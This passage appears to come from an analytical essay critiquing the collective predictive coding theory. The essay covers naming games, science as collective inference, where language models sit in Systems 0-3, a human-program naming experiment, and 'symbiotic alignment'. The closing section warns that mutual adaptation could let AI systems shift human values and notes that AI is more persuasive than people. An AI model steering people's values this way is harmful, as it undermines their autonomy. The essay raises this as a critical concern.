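A scientific community is a more realistic example than two agents naming fruit. In their paper on science, Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues treat experimental data as the observations, hypotheses as the private states and published papers as the shared signs. A scientist who submits a paper acts as the speaker, and a reviewer who judges it against their own understanding acts as the listener. In one example, several research teams test whether a drug works against a disease. No team can run every trial, but they combine their partial results through publication and review.

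In this model, a community can hold a well-founded view even when its members disagree or are individually mistaken. But it will miss a theory that nobody would ever propose, however well that theory fits the data, and it will explore alternatives more slowly if one topic or group becomes too influential. These points are sensible, but they follow from an analogy that the paper does not test against publication records. The naming game also requires reviewers to weigh a new paper against one current alternative and accept it with a calculated probability, which they rarely do.

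### Power, interests and deception

The model assumes that speakers sincerely propose signs in proportion to what they believe, and that listeners judge the signs only by their own evidence. Suppose the speaker in the worked example is a trader who always says B, whatever the evidence. A listener holding A accepts B half the time and never hears A again, so after ten rounds the listener holds B with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. The listener's evidence favours A by two to one, but this only delays the switch to B. Deference also distorts the outcome. A listener who accepts everything from a superior ends up with the superior's probabilities, 20 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B.

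Okumura and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out respect and authority, and they put the partners in separate rooms partly to reduce such effects. The equations for science include a symbol for each agent's rewards, but the choice of sign does not depend on it, so no agents in the model gain by giving a word a meaning that suits them.

This is a serious gap, because System 3 is supposed to cover norms and institutions as well as names. A trader and a customer may both know exactly how old a fish is and still disagree about whether to call it fresh. More evidence would not resolve their disagreement, because they have different interests in how the word is used. A law on rents or inheritance also settles a conflict between people with opposing interests, and one cannot judge it only by how well it helps everyone predict the world. CPC is much more plausible as an account of how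 cooperative people name things than of how societies form their institutions.

### Is society a subject?

Taniguchi and colleagues say that a group's signs reflect its members' combined evidence, and also that the collective itself minimizes the free energy in their equations. They describe the collective as a form of life that predicts the world. No individual has access to all the private states on which the shared sign depends. The science paper adds that the collective term, unlike the others, cannot be written as a sum over individuals.

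That last point gives the argument little support. The median income of a town is not a sum over its residents either, and nobody concludes that the town is a subject. The argument also moves too quickly from describing a group to claiming what the group is. Hoffmann's objection about the walking machine applies here too, since far too many things would qualify if fitting a description were enough.

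One example is *Atom as an Agent* (Hashimoto and Taniguchi, 2026), a later paper that applies CPC to simulated magnets. Each atom has a spin that points up or down, and the atoms play a version of the naming game in which the "name" is a number. An atom proposes a number based on its own spin, and its four nearest neighbours accept or reject it. In a grid of 1,024 atoms that began with random associations between spins and numbers, the shared number came to track the overall magnetization closely. Hashimoto and Taniguchi say that one can view agents connected in this way as a "super-agent".

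A magnet is a poor candidate for a subject. A computer program made the proposals and acceptances, using recorded spins that stayed fixed throughout each exchange. If the same equations fit both a magnet and a society, the fit alone cannot show that society is a subject. If magnets also counted as subjects, calling society a subject would no longer describe anything special about it.

People exchange words and decide whether to adopt them, so the members of a human group may themselves carry out the inference. If they follow something close to the naming game, it is reasonable to say that the group infers, much as a team of clerks can calculate a sum that no single clerk has seen in full. This supports the claim that thinking can be distributed across a group, but not that the group is an agent in the stronger sense. Such an agent also has to choose actions and pursue aims, and the group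 does not choose actions in the naming game. The equations in the System 0/1/2/3 paper treat the members' actions as given.

Even "minimizes" is too strong for a large society. The two-agent result concerns sampling signs in the right proportions and does not imply that larger groups talking in pairs will lower their free energy. The magnet study shows that local conversation can give a group's evidence too little weight. In a simple case where all 1,024 atoms have the same evidence, the version with four neighbours gives the shared number the weight of only five atoms' evidence, while proper pooling would use all of it.

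Taniguchi and colleagues call System 3 "supra-conscious", a label that is harder to assess because they do not define it. It could mean that language changes in ways no individual is aware of, which is true, but "non-conscious" would then be an equally good label. It could also mean that society has a consciousness of its own, above that of its members. Nothing in the equations supports this, since they have terms for beliefs and signs but none for experience. Taniguchi and colleagues leave open how language relates to consciousness.

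## Where does the theory place AI systems, and what has been tested?

The theory places large language models in Systems 1, 2 and 3. They learn from text that many people have written, which links them to System 3. They also produce answers on their own, sometimes at once and sometimes step by step, which looks more like Systems 1 and 2.

### Three places for a language model

Early AI programs searched through possibilities using explicit rules, which Taniguchi and colleagues count as slow thinking. Deep learning later enabled fast recognition of images and speech. Language models fit both descriptions. They generate text by repeatedly choosing a probable next word (or part of a word), a process researchers often compare to the intuitive responses of System 1.

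The same model can do something closer to System 2 by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, a method called chain-of-thought. With Self-Refine, the model checks its first answer and revises it. Reflexion adds a record of past mistakes that the model can consult. With ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools such as search engines. Taniguchi and colleagues compare this to a person who does a hard sum on paper or looks a word up in a dictionary. Many of these methods began as prompts for models that had already been trained, but current models learn much of this behaviour in training.

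The model still has only one mechanism. It generates one word after another, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. If next-word generation is System 1, then System 2 is the same process run for longer, using its own output as notes, which is close to the single-process view of human thinking. This account fits awkwardly with the theory's table, which pairs System 1 with world models and System 2 with language models, so that a language model belongs to System 2 even when it answers at once.

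The link to System 3 concerns where the model's knowledge comes from, so it is compatible with either of the other placements. Like a dictionary, a language model is a product of System 3, but it is not part of the process by which a group forms its language until its output begins to change how people speak and write.

### Text as pooled experience

In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) argue that a large language model is a "collective world model". If the CPC hypothesis is right and words fit the impressions of many speakers, the patterns in a language carry information about the world. "Mackerel" tends to appear near "striped", "oily" and "ice" because of what mackerel are like and what people do with them. A model has to learn such patterns to predict the next word well, so it can seem to understand fish as if it had handled them.

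In the CPC model, $w$ stood for a single sign. Here it stands for a whole text, and the language model estimates its probability one word at a time:

$$p(w) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. This corresponds to only one factor of the CPC model. The other two, $p(z_k \mid w)$ and $p(o_k \mid z_k)$, connect a sign to a person's impression and the impression to what that person observed. A model trained only on text has neither. It can learn that mackerel are striped because people have written so, but nothing connects the word to the sight of stripes. Training on images as well as text supplies part of that connection.

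In the plenary talk *Collective Predictive Coding and World Models in LLMs*, Taniguchi (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "world model". Roboticists usually mean an agent's own model of how its perceptions and actions are related. People who say that language models have world models often mean objective knowledge of the world. Taniguchi thinks the two may be connected. He cites work in which Osada and colleagues used vision-language models to estimate how reflective a surface is, to help a robot's proximity sensor. The models' knowledge, gained partly from text, thus supported low-level sensing.

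The System 0/1/2/3 paper says that language itself is the collective world model, which would make a language model a model of that world model. This formulation seems better than the one in *Beyond Individuals* (Taniguchi, 2025), which says only that shared linguistic structures "may" include collective world models learned through next-word prediction.

Text is also a biased sample of experience. Suppose one mackerel in 20 at the market is spoiled, and buyers write about half of the spoiled fish but only one in 50 of the good ones. About 57 per cent of the written reports will concern spoiled fish. The reports pool the experience of many buyers, but a model that treated them as a representative sample would put the share of spoiled fish at 57 per cent instead of 5. The naming game avoids this problem because both agents look at every object.

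The success of language models is only weak evidence for CPC, because they would learn a good deal about the world from text under any theory that allows people to write down what they know. For example, a model trained on railway timetables would learn when trains leave even if a single clerk had written them all. Evidence specific to CPC would have to show that the words themselves, and the way they divide things into kinds, combine observations from many speakers that no single speaker had in full.

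### Robots and the body

Taniguchi and colleagues make two criticisms of AI, one for each of the layers they added. The System 0 criticism is about robotics foundation models, which are large networks trained to control robots across many tasks. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the fish in the box" into movements. In their introduction, Taniguchi and colleagues say that these models concentrate on processing data and neglect the body's physical interactions. Later in the paper they soften this, saying that such models increasingly take account of Systems 0 and 3 and could bring all four systems together.

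A network that controls a real robot arm is subject to the arm's physics. If the arm has a soft wrist, the network learns from movements that worked with a soft wrist, so its commands can rely on the wrist's flexibility without representing it. But this training doesn't improve the wrist itself. Rückert and Neumann's pendulum simulations suggest that this is a drawback, because the best body depended on the controller. It is less clear that robot makers would gain much yet by relying more on the body, since Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that soft robots have trouble with noise and repeatability.

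Taniguchi's 2026 talk presents the four systems as a design for robots, with physics as System 0, reflex as System 1, deliberation as System 2 and collective symbols as System 3. Such a robot can use language to talk to people, to plan and to gain common sense. Language also helps shape the robot's internal representations, so it affects low-level processes as well as high-level ones.

The talk assigns reflexes to System 1, whereas the 2025 paper called System 0 "reflexive" and System 1 "intuitive". The change is an improvement, because a reflex needs a nerve or a circuit and System 0 is supposed to have neither. But the talk also illustrates System 0 with Genghis, a six-legged robot that Rodney Brooks built in 1989. Genghis walked without central planning, but electronic controllers moved its legs, so it does not meet the theory's definition of System 0.

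### Another "System 0"

The name "System 0" also has a different meaning. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) uses it for search engines, recommendation systems and language models that sort and select information before people start to think about it. Riva and colleagues introduced this meaning in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, before Taniguchi and colleagues posted their preprint.

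Taniguchi and Riva both place System 0 before System 1, but their definitions have almost nothing else in common. Riva's System 0 consists of digital processing, which Taniguchi's definition excludes. If someone looks up a recipe and sees only the results a search engine ranked highest, that ranking is part of Riva's System 0. Taniguchi's System 0 includes physical responses, such as the way a person's ankle gives when she stumbles on a loose stone.

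Taniguchi and colleagues' theory could still include the influence Riva describes. A ranked list of search results guides people much as a worn path does, so it fits their broad notion of canalization. Riva suggests studying this influence by letting people get used to an AI system, then taking it away to see which of their abilities had come to depend on it.

### Do AI systems change the language they use?

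On System 3, Taniguchi and colleagues argue that AI systems and robots have difficulty modifying the languages they use and contributing to culture. They note that in much research on groups of language models, the models vote, debate or simulate life in a small town, all in a language they learned beforehand. They also suggest that robots, whose bodies differ from ours, might develop linguistic structures of their own.

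Taken literally, the complaint is out of date. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, say that language models already influence how people use language, citing studies of academic writing and of speech. In their 2026 paper on joint attention, Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge using generative AI to brainstorm for the theory, draft text, and translate from Japanese. Their own model treats published papers as the shared signs of science, so under that model AI systems are already helping to produce those signs.

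The complaint is still partly valid if it concerns how a change comes about. A model can make a word more common without evaluating whether it fits the world better than another word. Two people who agree on a new word can also still be using it days later, whereas a language model can use the word consistently within a conversation but normally loses it afterwards, because its parameters stay fixed, unless the word is saved somewhere or included in later training data. In the theory's terms, such a model takes part in communication, System 3's short-term process, but much less directly in symbol emergence, the long-term one.

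Some experimental systems do learn from the exchange. Taniguchi's talk describes a captioning game by Matsui and colleagues, in which two vision-language models with different training are given the same picture. One model might propose "A dog leans out of the vehicle" while the other has a caption about a black car. The listener accepts or rejects the proposal as in the MHNG, then learns from the result. The models adjust their expressions to each other without losing what they had already learned. Because they start with English, the game is a better model of how an existing language changes than of how a language begins.

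### A person and a program name circles

Okumura and colleagues also tested the naming game between people and a computer program. The program was a statistical model, much simpler than a language model, that groups objects into clusters by their features. The researchers aimed for what they call co-creative learning, in which both sides pool partial information instead of one teaching the other.

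The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed data from 69, excluding those who were inactive or didn't follow the instructions. Each person worked with ten images of notched circles from three overlapping categories. The circles appeared in grey, so people could see their lightness, size and notch angle but not their colour. The program received the lightness and two further colour values. Neither the person nor the program had enough information to sort the circles accurately alone.

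The person and the program took turns proposing a name (A, B or C) for each circle, over 20 rounds of ten circles (200 interactions). People decided for themselves whether to accept the program's names, while the program followed one of three rules for accepting theirs: the Metropolis–Hastings (MH) rule, always accept, or always reject. The researchers then calculated how a single model with both sets of features would name the circles, and compared the result with the names the person and the program each used in the last five rounds.

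| Program's rule | People | Program's agreement with pooled answer | Person's agreement with pooled answer | Program's names against true categories | Person's sorting against true categories (start, end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MH | 26 | 0.765 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.438, 0.490 |
| Always accept | 20 | 0.717 | 0.722 | 0.469 | 0.394, 0.473 |
| Always reject | 23 | 0.468 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.344, 0.319 |

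A score of 1 is a perfect match in every column. In the last two, 0 is chance.

The program agreed with the pooled answer far more closely under the MH rule than when it rejected every name (p < 0.001). But a program that rejects every name cannot use the person's evidence, so this comparison shows only that the evidence was useful. Accepting every name is a more demanding comparison, and the researchers found no significant difference between that rule and the MH rule (p = 0.227). They add that this does not prove the two rules equally good. With 26 people in one group and 20 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

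In the simulations with simple objects, by contrast, accepting every name worked very badly. A likely reason is that both simulated agents accepted everything, whereas the person in this experiment kept rejecting names that did not fit. One selective listener may be enough to prevent most of the harm.

The results for people are weaker. Their sorting improved slightly under the MH rule and under always accept, but no difference between groups was significant. More than half of the final gap between the MH and always-reject groups existed at the start. The program's private categories did not differ detectably between the rules. The clear gain was in the names the program used, so the experiment is better evidence that a program can learn from a person's judgements than that each side changed how the other categorises the circles.

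People's decisions followed the theory more closely than in the earlier experiment with human pairs. Fitting $ar + b$ to the acceptance rates, as before, gave averages of $a = 0.645$ and $b = 0.201$. With these values, people would accept about 20 per cent of the names they should almost always refuse, compared with 48 per cent in the earlier experiment. The listener in the earlier worked example would hold B about 71 per cent of the time, which is closer than before to the correct 67 per cent.

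People may be less polite to a computer than to another person, although the tasks also differed. Part of the fit could also come from the method itself, because the researchers estimated people's beliefs partly from the names they had accepted.

Okumura and colleagues state that the experiment does not establish alignment of values or goals. Its task involved notched circles and had a correct answer.

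### Symbiotic alignment

Taniguchi and others nevertheless think this kind of exchange could become part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) criticizes the usual approach as one-way control. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would score well. This method does not account for how people adapt to the model in turn, or for effects on whole societies, such as the polarization that the paper attributes to algorithms designed to hold each user's attention.

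The alternative is to treat people and AI systems as members of one group that forms shared signs. Each agent still pursues its own rewards, but the objective also includes the collective regularization term from the group's free energy. Developers would have to build AI agents capable of co-creative learning, as well as trust-building social mechanisms that the paper calls "gardeners".

The goal is plurality, which the paper describes as a stable distribution of shared beliefs with several peaks, so that different worldviews can exist side by side without everyone having to agree. However, a society split into two hostile camps would also have a distribution with two peaks. Healthy plurality differs from polarization in how the groups deal with each other, which the shape of the distribution does not show. The paper says that worldviews should coexist through negotiation, and a practical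 measure of success would need to capture whether they do.

A more serious worry is that mutual adaptation would let AI systems change what people value. In the earlier worked example of the naming game, a listener whose own evidence favoured A ended up holding B two thirds of the time. This is an improvement if A and B are names for a fish, because the speaker had the stronger evidence. But if they are views about how to treat old people, and the speaker is an AI system, the person has come to hold the AI's view most of the time, though no one has shown that it is better. The rule counts both sides' leanings equally, so an AI's leanings about values would count as much as a person's.

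This could happen without any deception, and existing systems may be less even-handed than the naming game. Riva cites work by Glickman and Sharot showing that feedback between people and AI alters human perceptual, emotional and social judgements. He also cites a study by Salvi and colleagues for the claim that AI systems are more persuasive than people. Millions of people may also use one company's model, so a small bias in it could move many of them in the same direction.

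Okumura and colleagues reply that AI systems already influence people, which makes one-way alignment either insufficient or impossible. They are right that developers should not treat human judgement as if AI left it untouched. But developers could measure and limit this influence, and its existence does not justify designing systems to adapt people further. *Symbiotic Alignment* also aims to preserve individual autonomy. To do so in practice, its agents would need a way to distinguish disagreements about facts, where pooling evidence helps, from disagreements about values. Many everyday words, such as "fresh" and "fair", involve both facts and values.
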